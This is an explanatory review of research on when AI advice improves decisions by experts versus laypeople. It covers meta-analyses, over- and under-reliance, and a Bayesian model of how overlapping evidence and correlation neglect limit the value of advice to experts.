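# When AI Assistance Helps Experts and When It Helps Laypeople

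## What it means for a person and an AI to complement each other

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a task better together than either would alone. Researchers look for it in medicine, finance, law and office work, where people increasingly consult an AI system before they decide. Whether it occurs depends a good deal on the person's expertise. A specialist already knows much of what the system has to offer, while someone without training may get an answer from it that they could never have produced themselves.

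In most experiments, a person faces a case, such as an X-ray or a loan application, sees an AI's prediction or answer, and makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Some researchers ask participants for an answer first, then show the advice and let them revise, while others show the advice from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found the answer-first design in 20 of 22 studies. This design records what people thought before they saw the advice, but it doesn't closely resemble a clinic where the software's output is already on the screen.

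A person and an AI can complement each other only if they sometimes give different answers. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace these differences to two sources. One side may have information that the other lacks (a radiologist can talk to the patient), or the two may process the same information differently.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert has training and practice in the task, a novice works in the field but has little experience, and a layperson has no training in it. Research often uses these terms more loosely. Many studies divide people only into "domain experts" and "lay users", according to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), and experts seldom take part even when the task calls for them. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants in 20 of their 22 studies as "novices", but most of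 these participants were crowd workers or other lay users.

Researchers measure expertise by credentials, years of practice, asking people how expert they are, or testing them without AI. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) set the threshold for expertise at one year of university coursework in entomology. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review of cancer imaging, grouped readers into those with fewer than five years of practice, five to nine, and ten or more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an experiment on financial advice, used how expert people considered themselves.

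These measures can identify different people as experts. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, asked 481 German health professionals whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, a softening of tissue by fluid. Those with a relevant qualification were right on 85.0% of the images and the rest on 73.2%. People with more than five years of work experience were also more accurate than those with less, at 80.4% to 73.1%, but experience had no detectable effect in a regression that included qualification and self-confidence. Choosing experts by seniority would therefore have produced a less accurate group than choosing them by qualification.

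Self-confidence predicted accuracy among those clinicians, but it is not a safe guide elsewhere. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 life-science professionals in six workshops rated themselves and one another, then estimated facts from their own fields. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, but peer ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. The groups were small (13 to 25 people, five to ten questions) and most of the correlations with accuracy were in the expected direction, so a modest link may well exist, though one much weaker than the participants assumed.

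Testing people without AI is the most direct measure of their skill, but luck can distort the results. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of scans will look unskilled, and if their luck evens out when they read the same scans with AI, they will seem to gain a lot from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) show how large this error can be in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists. Weaker readers appeared to benefit more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the association was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict the benefit either.

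### The choice of baseline

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. Complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues and many others call synergy, means that the person with AI does better than both the unaided person and the AI alone. In substitution, the AI supplies what the person's expertise would have, and the person adds little or nothing to its output. Augmentation and substitution can happen together, as when a layperson does far better than before by copying every answer from a good AI but contributes nothing.

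Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why the baseline matters. Participants worked on different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI when classifying birds. Augmentation, the gain over people working alone, was therefore larger for hotel reviews, at 14 points compared with 9. But only the bird classifiers did better than the AI alone. The people judging reviews would have scored four points higher by accepting all the AI's answers.

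Researchers cannot see this difference, or detect complementarity, unless they also test the AI alone, and most do not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance) from newer experiments with generative AI, but only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone. The pooled results show augmentation on average but not complementarity, and the finding about complementarity rests on those 171 effect sizes.

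Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure when the AI can't be used alone. If the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis, for example, the practical question is whether the doctor does better with the AI. The result also depends on what "alone" means. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), both the human-only and AI-only conditions included recommendations from a conventional algorithm. The human-AI team scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of those two conditions. This is complementarity, but relative to a person who already had some help.

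A stricter comparison sets the human-AI pair against two people or two AI systems, since a second opinion of any kind may help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for image classification in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, using a statistical model to combine the answers. Human and machine judgments correlated at about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two humans, so adding a machine usually helped a person more than adding a second person. But a person paired with a weak enough classifier did not always outperform two people.

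Even a proper finding of complementarity has limits. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that the standard is purely relative. A person who is right on 30 cases in 100 and an AI that is right on 35 meet it if together they get 36 right. The definition also ignores how much time and effort the extra case took, and nobody can apply it until the correct answers are known.

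### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 88 out of 100 cases, and an expert and a layperson each judge the same cases.

| Cases out of 100 | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both person and AI right | 80 | 56 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 4 |
| Only the AI right | 8 | 32 |
| Neither right | 7 | 8 |
| Person alone | 85 | 60 |
| AI alone | 88 | 88 |
| Best possible team | 93 | 92 |

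If a person and an AI always settled on the right answer when either had it, the expert would get 93 cases right, 8 more than alone, and the layperson would get 92, up 32 from 60. This maximum improvement is the marginal value of the advice. It is four times as large for the layperson, although the AI is the same, because the layperson has less information overlap with the AI, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Of the 88 cases the AI got right, the expert alone also got 80 right and the layperson 56.

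The expert and the layperson could each add about the same amount to the AI's score. The best possible team beats the AI by 5 points with the expert and by 4 with the layperson, because a team can only gain on cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. So laypeople can show a large augmentation effect even when there is almost no room for complementarity. A layperson who accepts every AI answer scores 88, three points more than the unaided expert. This substitution may be an excellent outcome for someone who cannot afford an expert.

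The ceiling holds only if the team must choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish the gain from choosing well between those answers from a second kind of gain, in which the person and the AI reach an answer that neither had at the start. In their illustration, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, the AI finds no cancer, and by comparing their reasons they conclude that the tumour is benign. A team can therefore sometimes recover cases that both initially get wrong, though simply accepting or rejecting the AI's advice will not do so when both began with the same mistake.

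### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Nobody reaches the ceiling in practice, since it requires knowing whether the person or the AI is right each time they disagree. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, which can make the expert give up as many as 5 correct answers and the layperson 4. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which can make the expert miss as many as 8 correct answers and the layperson 32.

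*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the result. Let *h* be the share of right advice that the person follows, and *f* the share of wrong advice. In terms of the table, where only disagreements matter:

team score = both right + *h* × (only the AI right) + (1 − *f*) × (only the person right)

Suppose the expert and the layperson judge advice equally well, each following three quarters of the AI's correct advice and a quarter of its incorrect advice. The expert's team scores 80 + 6 + 3.75 = 89.75, and the layperson's scores 56 + 24 + 3 = 83. The layperson gains 23 points and the expert fewer than 5, but only the expert's team beats the AI.

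Beating the AI is very hard for a layperson. To do it, a person must keep more right answers of their own than they reject from the AI. An expert who keeps all 5 of their own can reject up to 4 of the AI's 8 and still beat it, while a layperson who keeps all 4 can reject only 3 of the AI's 32.

The original formula fills in the table by multiplying the two accuracies, which assumes that a person's errors and an AI's errors are independent. For the expert here, that would leave about 2 cases that neither gets right instead of 7, so the best possible team would score 98. The correlation that Steyvers and colleagues measured suggests that this score is too high.

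Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. Some count every case where the AI is wrong and the final decision is wrong too. Others count only cases where the person began with the right answer and gave it up. For example, an expert and a layperson might never give up a right answer of their own, but make the same mistake as the AI whenever they and the AI are both wrong. By the broader count, the expert would over-rely on 7 of the AI's 12 errors and the layperson on 8, but by the narrower count neither would over-rely at all. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that took each approach, so rates of over-reliance from different papers may not be comparable. The narrower count also requires the person's first answer, which studies that show the advice from the start don't collect.

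*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lays out data from seven clinical studies in the same way and finds complementarity in three. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists read knee scans with advice from a simulated AI. Only the AI was right in 284 readings, and the radiologists rejected its advice in 238 of them. The radiologists were 76% accurate without advice and 77% with it, while the AI was 80% accurate. Accuracy would have been 95% if the right answer had been chosen whenever either the radiologist or the AI had it.

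In all four studies, clinicians kept most of their own correct answers and rejected more correct advice than they accepted, according to counts by Campagner and colleagues. These counts fit under-reliance better than the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. All four studies also used simulated AI, so the clinicians' caution may not carry over to a tool they know from daily work.

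In one of the three successes, people often over-relied on the AI. Twenty-one endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool, and 540 times they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also accepted the AI's advice on 827 of the 1,078 occasions when only the AI was right. These gains outweighed the losses, so their accuracy with the AI was 80%, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the AI alone.

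### What the result depends on

An AI adviser can help with the cases that it gets right and the person gets wrong. There are 8 such cases for this expert and 32 for this layperson. How the person weighs the advice determines how many of those cases the team gets right, and how many of their own correct answers the person gives up.

Both of these assume that the person already has the AI's answer. That is true of software that reads every scan automatically. With a chatbot, the result also depends on whether the person can describe the case, ask a useful question and find the answer in the reply. If a layperson leaves out the one symptom that matters, the AI can no longer be expected to be right on 88 cases in 100.

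Finally, it matters whether the person can check the AI's answer. An expert who gets an unexpected diagnosis can go back to the scan and look for the sign that would support it. A layperson may only be able to judge how convincing the answer sounds. If sounding convincing has no relation to being right, the layperson in the example does best by accepting every answer, and scores 88.

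## What the pooled experiments show

Two meta-analyses by the same team pool the results of hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. The earlier one, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers the 106 experiments mentioned above, which come from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested conventional rather than generative AI. Each had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

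The reviews report these differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 2024 figure for augmentation is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it. The figure for complementarity is −0.23, a small loss.

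### The automated update

Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do nearly all the reviewing for AutoAnalysis, the October 2026 update. The team began in June with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows the citations to and from every qualifying paper, and repeats the search as new papers come in. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the effect sizes.

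The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments in English that use generative AI. Unlike the 2024 review, it doesn't require a test of the AI alone.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for complementarity | 370 | 171 |
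| Complementarity, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two reviews share almost no papers, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern was not peculiar to older AI. The figure for generative AI also doesn't continue the rise seen in the 2024 review, where complementarity went from −0.56 among papers published in 2020 to 0.11 among those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that rise might be the start of a slow improvement.

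But the −0.35 calls for more caution than the 0.53. It comes from just 54 experiments, while the augmentation result comes from 451. Researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make complementarity look rarer in these 54 experiments than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also flagged 8 of the 54 as outliers. Without them, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

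### Who is stronger alone

In both reviews, the result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these separately and found that people with AI beat unaided people by 0.73 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.53. This is consistent with people taking some of the AI's good advice and rejecting the rest.

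In the other 121 comparisons, people outperformed the AI, and the combination beat people alone by 0.39. This counts as complementarity, but the test is easier because people who are ahead of the AI only have to improve on their own score.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may well be true, but the pooled results can't establish it. A similar pattern would appear even if everyone judged advice equally well, as in the hundred-case example above, where only the expert's team beat the AI.

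The 2026 update shows a similar pattern for augmentation. People gained a lot from generative AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when it was weaker. As models improve, the AI will be stronger in more experiments. All else being equal, this should lead to larger gains over unaided people and fewer cases of complementarity.

The kind of task matters too, partly for the same reason. In the 2024 review, complementarity was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people choose between options or give a number, and 0.19 for creation tasks such as writing. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks was not, since it rests on 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments,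 the person and the AI each made the whole decision, so the AI duplicated the person's work.

In the update, generative AI did much better than people on decision tasks but only about matched them on creation tasks. Some of the apparent difference between deciding and creating may therefore come from how strong the AI was relative to people, rather than from the type of task.

Complementarity also varied widely by type of data in the 2024 review. It was close to zero for images, at 0.07, but −1.08 when participants worked from numbers. Only 24 effect sizes involved numerical data, so this is weak evidence about finance in general. One plausible explanation is that people have little to add to a model given the same figures.

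### Division of labour and explanations

Researchers can give the person and the AI different parts of the work instead of having both answer every case. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients. This reached 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images it was confident about and passed the rest to a person, which also did better than either the person or the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI summaries, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. The average effect size was 0.22, but it is based on only four effect sizes, and the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

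The evidence in the 2026 update is more encouraging. Experiments with some division of labour showed both larger augmentation and better complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all their comparisons of this kind as exploratory, because they ran many without correcting for multiple comparisons and because features of experiments tend to occur together. For example, a team that divides the work carefully may also have chosen a task that suits such division.

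The two reviews differ on explanations. In the 2024 review, complementarity was almost the same with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21). In the update, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. The results could both be right, because language models give explanations in prose, while earlier experiments commonly used highlighted words or feature weights. But the larger gain doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, since an explanation that simply persuades people to accept more answers will also raise their scores if the AI is usually right.

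### Crowdworkers, laypeople and experts

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from generative AI than other participants. If they were representative of laypeople, this would count against the argument that people who know less have more to gain from advice.

Crowdworkers are a poor stand-in for laypeople, though. They are defined by how researchers recruited them, which reveals little about what they know. The comparison group can include students and office workers as well as doctors, and many of them may be novices at the task. Crowdworkers also earn more per hour by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to read a long answer closely, and researchers may choose easier tasks for them. Any of these differences could produce smaller gains. The finding is a reason to doubt that results from crowdworkers carry over to other groups, but it doesn't show whether laypeople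 benefit less than experts. In the 2024 review, augmentation was nearly the same for crowdworkers (0.62) and everyone else (0.66).

The 2026 paper reports no comparison by expertise. The 2024 review does, in its supplement, where Vaccaro and colleagues sorted participants into experts and non-experts:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.83) | 0.63 (0.49 to 0.76) |
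| Complementarity, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.51 to 0.04) | −0.23 (−0.42 to −0.04) |

For these figures, the supplement lists 235 effect sizes for experts and 164 for crowdworkers, which together are 29 more than the total of 370. Unless at least 29 effect sizes came from crowdworkers who also counted as experts, the counts for experts and non-experts have probably been swapped. The estimates for the two groups are so similar that swapping them too would hardly change the conclusion.

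These averages come from different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems, so they don't show that expertise makes no difference. A specialist reading scans with a specialist tool and a member of the public judging hotel reviews with a text classifier might gain equally, but we still wouldn't know how they would compare on the same scans.

Hedges' *g* also makes experts and laypeople harder to compare, because it measures gains relative to the spread of scores. If the standard deviation is 5 points for experts and 15 for laypeople, a 5-point gain gives a *g* of about 1 for experts and 0.33 for laypeople. To learn how expertise changes the value of advice, researchers need to give both groups the same cases and the same AI, and report gains in points as well as in *g*.

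The 2024 review also leaves out tasks that people can't do at all without help, because it included only experiments that had a score for people working alone. These may be the tasks where AI matters most for laypeople.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of the pooled studies gave participants little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI, because participants never found out which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer during the task. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, and none from people doing their ordinary jobs.

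Feedback alone had no clear effect. Complementarity was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, complementarity was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), a clear loss. With both, it was 0.3, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

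This hypothesis is sensible, and if it is right, the 2024 review may have found no benefit from explanations because most participants had no way of telling good ones from bad ones. But the evidence is thin. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies and can't show that feedback caused the difference. The favourable estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, and according to the list in the supplement to Berger and colleagues, only four studies combined feedback with explanations. Their tasks included predicting reoffending, classifying beer reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. The result kept the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, which makes a single confounder less likely but doesn't rule out a combination.

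Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data from three studies and found that participants agreed more with a better-performing AI over the course of a session, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Averages over a whole session would hide this improvement, so the 2024 figures may understate what people can do once they know a system.

How far this applies to professionals depends on their work. They may use the same tool for months, which gives them far more practice than 30 cases, but they might learn the right answer late or never. A lender, for instance, doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

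### How much weight the averages can bear

Results vary widely around these averages. In both reviews, chance in sampling participants explains less than 10% of the variation between effect sizes. Among the 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks in the 2024 review, 140 showed complementarity and 175 did not. The pooled loss therefore does not predict the result at a particular hospital or bank.

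The estimates of augmentation may also be somewhat too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither review found statistically significant evidence of this pattern for complementarity.

The automated pipeline could have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves as a sanity check. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, examine 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts, and the disagreements over full texts arose where it couldn't open the paper. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but a sample of 30 can't rule out mistakes in as many as one paper in ten. A stronger reason to believe the overall pattern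 is that the team had already found it by hand in other papers.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can fault people's decisions only if the participants had enough information to work out the best one. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

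In one of their example experiments, people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. A simplified calculation shows why the delay rate matters. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is correct 80% of the time. If only 10 flights in 100 are delayed, the AI will flag 8 of them along with 18 punctual ones, so a warning is correct only 31% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, participants should heed the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second, but they haven't been told which case applies.

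The objection does not affect the pooled averages. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raised accuracy, even if participants lacked this information. But the objection undermines the common explanation that people fall short of the AI because they are biased or rely on it badly, since some of them may have made reasonable guesses about facts that the researchers withheld. Experts know from practice how common a disease or a default is, but this knowledge can mislead them if the experiment contains far more sick patients or bad loans than they see at work.

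## Why an AI adviser often repeats what the expert knows

Much of what AI systems learn comes from experts, so AI advice often contains little that an expert hasn't already considered. An AI that helps a layperson can even make an expert perform worse.

### Where the overlap comes from

The earliest case is the rule-based expert system of the 1970s and 1980s. To build one, programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN this way to advise doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. Such a system could be valuable to a doctor in another field, but the specialists who had supplied the rules could learn almost nothing new from it.

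Modern systems learn from data instead of interviews, but experts produce much of the data. A language model learns medicine and law largely from textbooks, papers and case reports that specialists wrote and other specialists have read. An image classifier often learns from thousands of old scans that radiologists have labeled with diagnoses. If those labels record opinions rather than biopsy results, the classifier learns to predict what a radiologist would say, including the mistakes radiologists tend to make.

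The person and the AI may also be looking at the same evidence about the case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that mainly summarises an X-ray the expert has already read. The AI can still help a non-expert, but it adds almost nothing for the expert.

Finally, developers may tune a system to agree with expert judgment, partly because people trust a system that agrees with them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes how an AI that matches its user's judgment earns trust but can reinforce the user's errors, while an AI built to cover the user's weaknesses often performs worse where the user is strong. The user may then ignore the second kind of AI when they most need it.

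An AI adviser's information rarely overlaps completely with the expert's. No specialist has read the whole literature, and a model trained on the labels of a hundred radiologists can average out their individual quirks. People and machines can also make different mistakes on the same material, as they did in the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

### A model of shared evidence

Amin, Bennouna and their co-authors turn this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as a house's sale price. There are many small, independent clues to the answer. The person has some and the AI has some, and each averages the clues it has into a single estimate.

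The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. There are three precisions:

- *t0* is the precision of the prior, which is what anyone would guess before looking at the case.
- *tH* is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- *tA* is the precision of the AI's evidence.

A fourth quantity, the overlap coefficient *L*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all the clues are new to the person, to 1, when none are.

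To find what the AI adds, take its estimate and remove the part that the person's own estimate would predict. The precision of the remainder is

new precision = (1 − *L*)² / (1/*tA* − *L*²/*tH*)

When *L* is 0, this equals *tA*, so the person gets the full benefit of the AI's evidence. As *L* approaches 1, it falls toward zero, no matter how accurate the AI is by itself.

The loss is the average squared error. A person working alone has a loss of 1/(*t0* + *tH*), and one who uses the AI perfectly has a loss of 1/(*t0* + *tH* + new precision). The marginal value of the advice is the difference between the two. It rises with the AI's precision and falls as the overlap grows. It also falls as the person's own precision grows, because the same amount of new information reduces the loss less for someone who already has a lot.

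Few people use advice perfectly, so Amin and colleagues split the actual result in two:

gain from the AI = marginal value of the advice − cost of misusing it

The loss from misuse is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the one a perfect user with the same information would make. If this loss exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. Whatever mistake the person makes, the split between marginal value and misuse loss holds exactly for squared error and some other scoring rules, including log loss, which scores probability forecasts.

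### Counting the same evidence twice

The model examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's estimate as independent of one's own. Economists have found this habit in laboratory experiments and financial decisions, and there is some evidence of it among radiologists. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. Their agreement is not additional evidence for the diagnosis if the same shadow on the scan misled them both.

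Someone who neglects the correlation weights each source by its precision, which would be correct if the sources were independent. With *T* = *t0* + *tH* + *tA*, the expected loss is

loss with correlation neglect = 1/*T* + 2*L* × *tA*/*T*²

The first term is the loss the person would have if all the evidence were independent. The second is the loss added by overlap. It contains a 2 because the variance of the sum of two errors includes their covariance twice.

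In this formula, a very weak AI reduces the first term by about *tA*/(*t0* + *tH*)² and raises the second by about 2*L* times that amount, so the two effects cancel when *L* is 1/2. If less than half of the AI's evidence is already familiar, even a person who ignores the overlap entirely will benefit from an AI of any strength. If more than half is familiar, a weak AI makes that person do worse.

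### The same AI for an expert and a layperson

Suppose that house prices in a district average $300,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. In units of $100,000, the standard deviation is 1, so *t0* = 1. The AI has *tA* = 2, so its evidence is typically off by about $71,000. An expert valuer has *tH* = 4, or a typical error of $50,000, and already has 80% of the AI's information. A layperson has *tH* = 0.5, or a typical error of $141,000, and has 10% of the AI's information.

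| | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision of own evidence, *tH* | 4 | 0.5 |
| Overlap with the AI, *L* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New precision from the AI | 0.12 | 1.69 |
| Loss alone | 0.200 | 0.667 |
| Loss with perfect use of the AI | 0.195 | 0.314 |
| Loss with correlation neglect | 0.208 | 0.318 |
| Loss of the AI alone | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Marginal value of the advice | 0.005 | 0.353 |
| Cost of misuse | 0.013 | 0.005 |

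The same AI harmed the expert and helped the layperson, although both double-counted the evidence they shared with it. The expert had only 0.005 to gain from the AI and lost 0.013 by double-counting. The layperson shared so little evidence with the AI that double-counting hardly mattered.

The expert's typical error after combining all the evidence rises from about $44,700 to $45,600, while the layperson's falls from $81,600 to $56,400. The harm to the expert is small enough that an experiment would need many cases to detect it.

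Suppose an expert's own evidence points to $400,000 for a house. Allowing for the district average, the expert would estimate $380,000. The AI's evidence then also points to $400,000. Since most of that evidence is familiar, the expert should raise the estimate by only about $500, but an expert who neglects the correlation raises it to $385,700. That expert also becomes overconfident, expecting a typical error of $37,800 when the true figure is $45,600. The loss in the table doesn't include any harm from this overconfidence, such as a decision not to seek a second opinion.

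Overlap only partly explains why the expert gains so little. With no overlap, the expert would gain 0.057 from the advice, about twelve times the gain with overlap but still only a sixth of what the layperson gains. The rest of the gap comes from diminishing returns, so an expert would usually gain less than a layperson on this kind of task even from an AI designed to avoid repeating what the expert knows.

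### Impairment, complementarity and automation

As the AI improves, someone who neglects the correlation can pass through up to three regimes. In the first, impairment, the person does best alone. In the second, complementarity, the person and the AI do best together. In the third, automation, the AI does best alone.

Impairment occurs only when *L* is above 1/2, and it ends when *tA* reaches (*t0* + *tH*)(2*L* − 1). In most cases, automation begins at the *tA* that solves 2*L* × *tA*(*t0* + *tA*) = *tH*(*t0* + *tH* + *tA*). These formulas give the following ranges for the two people in the example.

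| Best performer | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | *tA* below 3 | never |
| Person with the AI | *tA* from 3 to 4.36 | *tA* below 2.83 |
| AI alone | *tA* above 4.36 | *tA* above 2.83 |

The example AI, with precision *tA* = 2, is too weak to help this expert but about right for this layperson. If its precision rose to 3.5, the expert would start to benefit. The layperson would also benefit more, but would do even better by accepting the AI's estimate unchanged.

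For the expert, a slightly better AI can also be worse than a very poor one. The expert's loss rises from 0.200 with no AI to a peak of 0.211 when *tA* is about 1.15, then falls, returning to 0.200 only when *tA* reaches 3. Up to the peak, each improvement in the AI gives the expert more familiar evidence to double-count and too little new evidence to make up for it.

There is no complementarity at any level of AI capability if the overlap exceeds 1/2 + *tH*/(2(*t0* + *tH*)), which is 0.9 for this expert and 0.67 for this layperson. Above that limit, the best choice is the person alone until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and then the AI alone. When the two are about equally precise, the person with the AI does worse than either would alone.

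Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. This follows from their assumptions, but it depends on people not getting better at using AI. A perfect user never does worse than the AI alone, because they can always use its answer. In the model, the AI alone outperforms people using AI only because they keep giving too much weight to evidence the AI has already taken into account.

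### Whether better models overlap less

The regimes above hold *L* fixed while *tA* rises. Amin and colleagues justify this with a sampling argument. Suppose an AI could use 1,000 clues, and the expert knows 800 of them. If a weak model picks up 100 clues at random, the expert will already know about 80 of them. If a stronger model picks up 500, the expert will already know about 400. The overlap is about 80% in both cases, so it depends on the field and the person rather than on how good the model is.

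The argument fails if the pool of available clues changes. Suppose a new sensor adds 1,000 clues that the expert never sees. The expert now knows 800 of 2,000 clues, so the overlap drops to 40%, below the cutoff. Changes in how people work can have a similar effect, for instance if a doctor stops reading the laboratory results that the AI summarises and spends the time examining the patient.

The assumption of random picking is also doubtful. Language models probably learn widely repeated facts before obscure ones, and experts are most likely to know the widely repeated facts in their field. If so, early models would mostly tell experts what they already know, and later models would increasingly tell them new things.

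The overlap *L* also can't exceed *tH*/*tA*, because the AI can't share more evidence with the person than the person has. For the expert in the example, an overlap of 0.8 is possible only until *tA* reaches 5. At that point the AI has all the expert's evidence and more, so even a perfect user can only match the AI's score. Any further improvement in the AI must come from evidence the expert lacks, which lowers the overlap.

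### When a second opinion is worth far more to an expert

Advice isn't always worth less to people who know more, although everything so far suggests that it is. Amin and colleagues prove that the marginal value of an AI's information can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero to arbitrarily large. Their best example is a rare disease.

Suppose the disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of those who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. In a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 people without it, so a patient the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The same is true of a patient the AI flags. If treatment is too risky to give at those odds, neither flag can change what happens to the patient, so each is almost worthless by itself.

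If the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, both will flag 490 of the sick patients but only about 100 of the healthy ones. A patient flagged by both therefore has an 83.1% chance of being sick, which may well justify treatment. In this case the AI is useful only if the doctor is accurate, because neither can reach the treatment threshold alone.

The result depends almost entirely on the AI's errors being independent of the doctor's. Suppose instead that the AI also flags half of the healthy people the doctor wrongly flagged, perhaps because both read the same ambiguous scan. Both then flag about 5,000 healthy people as well as the 490 sick ones, so the probability that someone flagged by both is sick is only 9%. A doctor who ignored the correlation would believe it was 83% and might treat ten healthy people for every sick one. A second opinion is most useful when the AI works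 from different evidence, such as a blood test when the doctor has examined the patient.

### Misplaced trust

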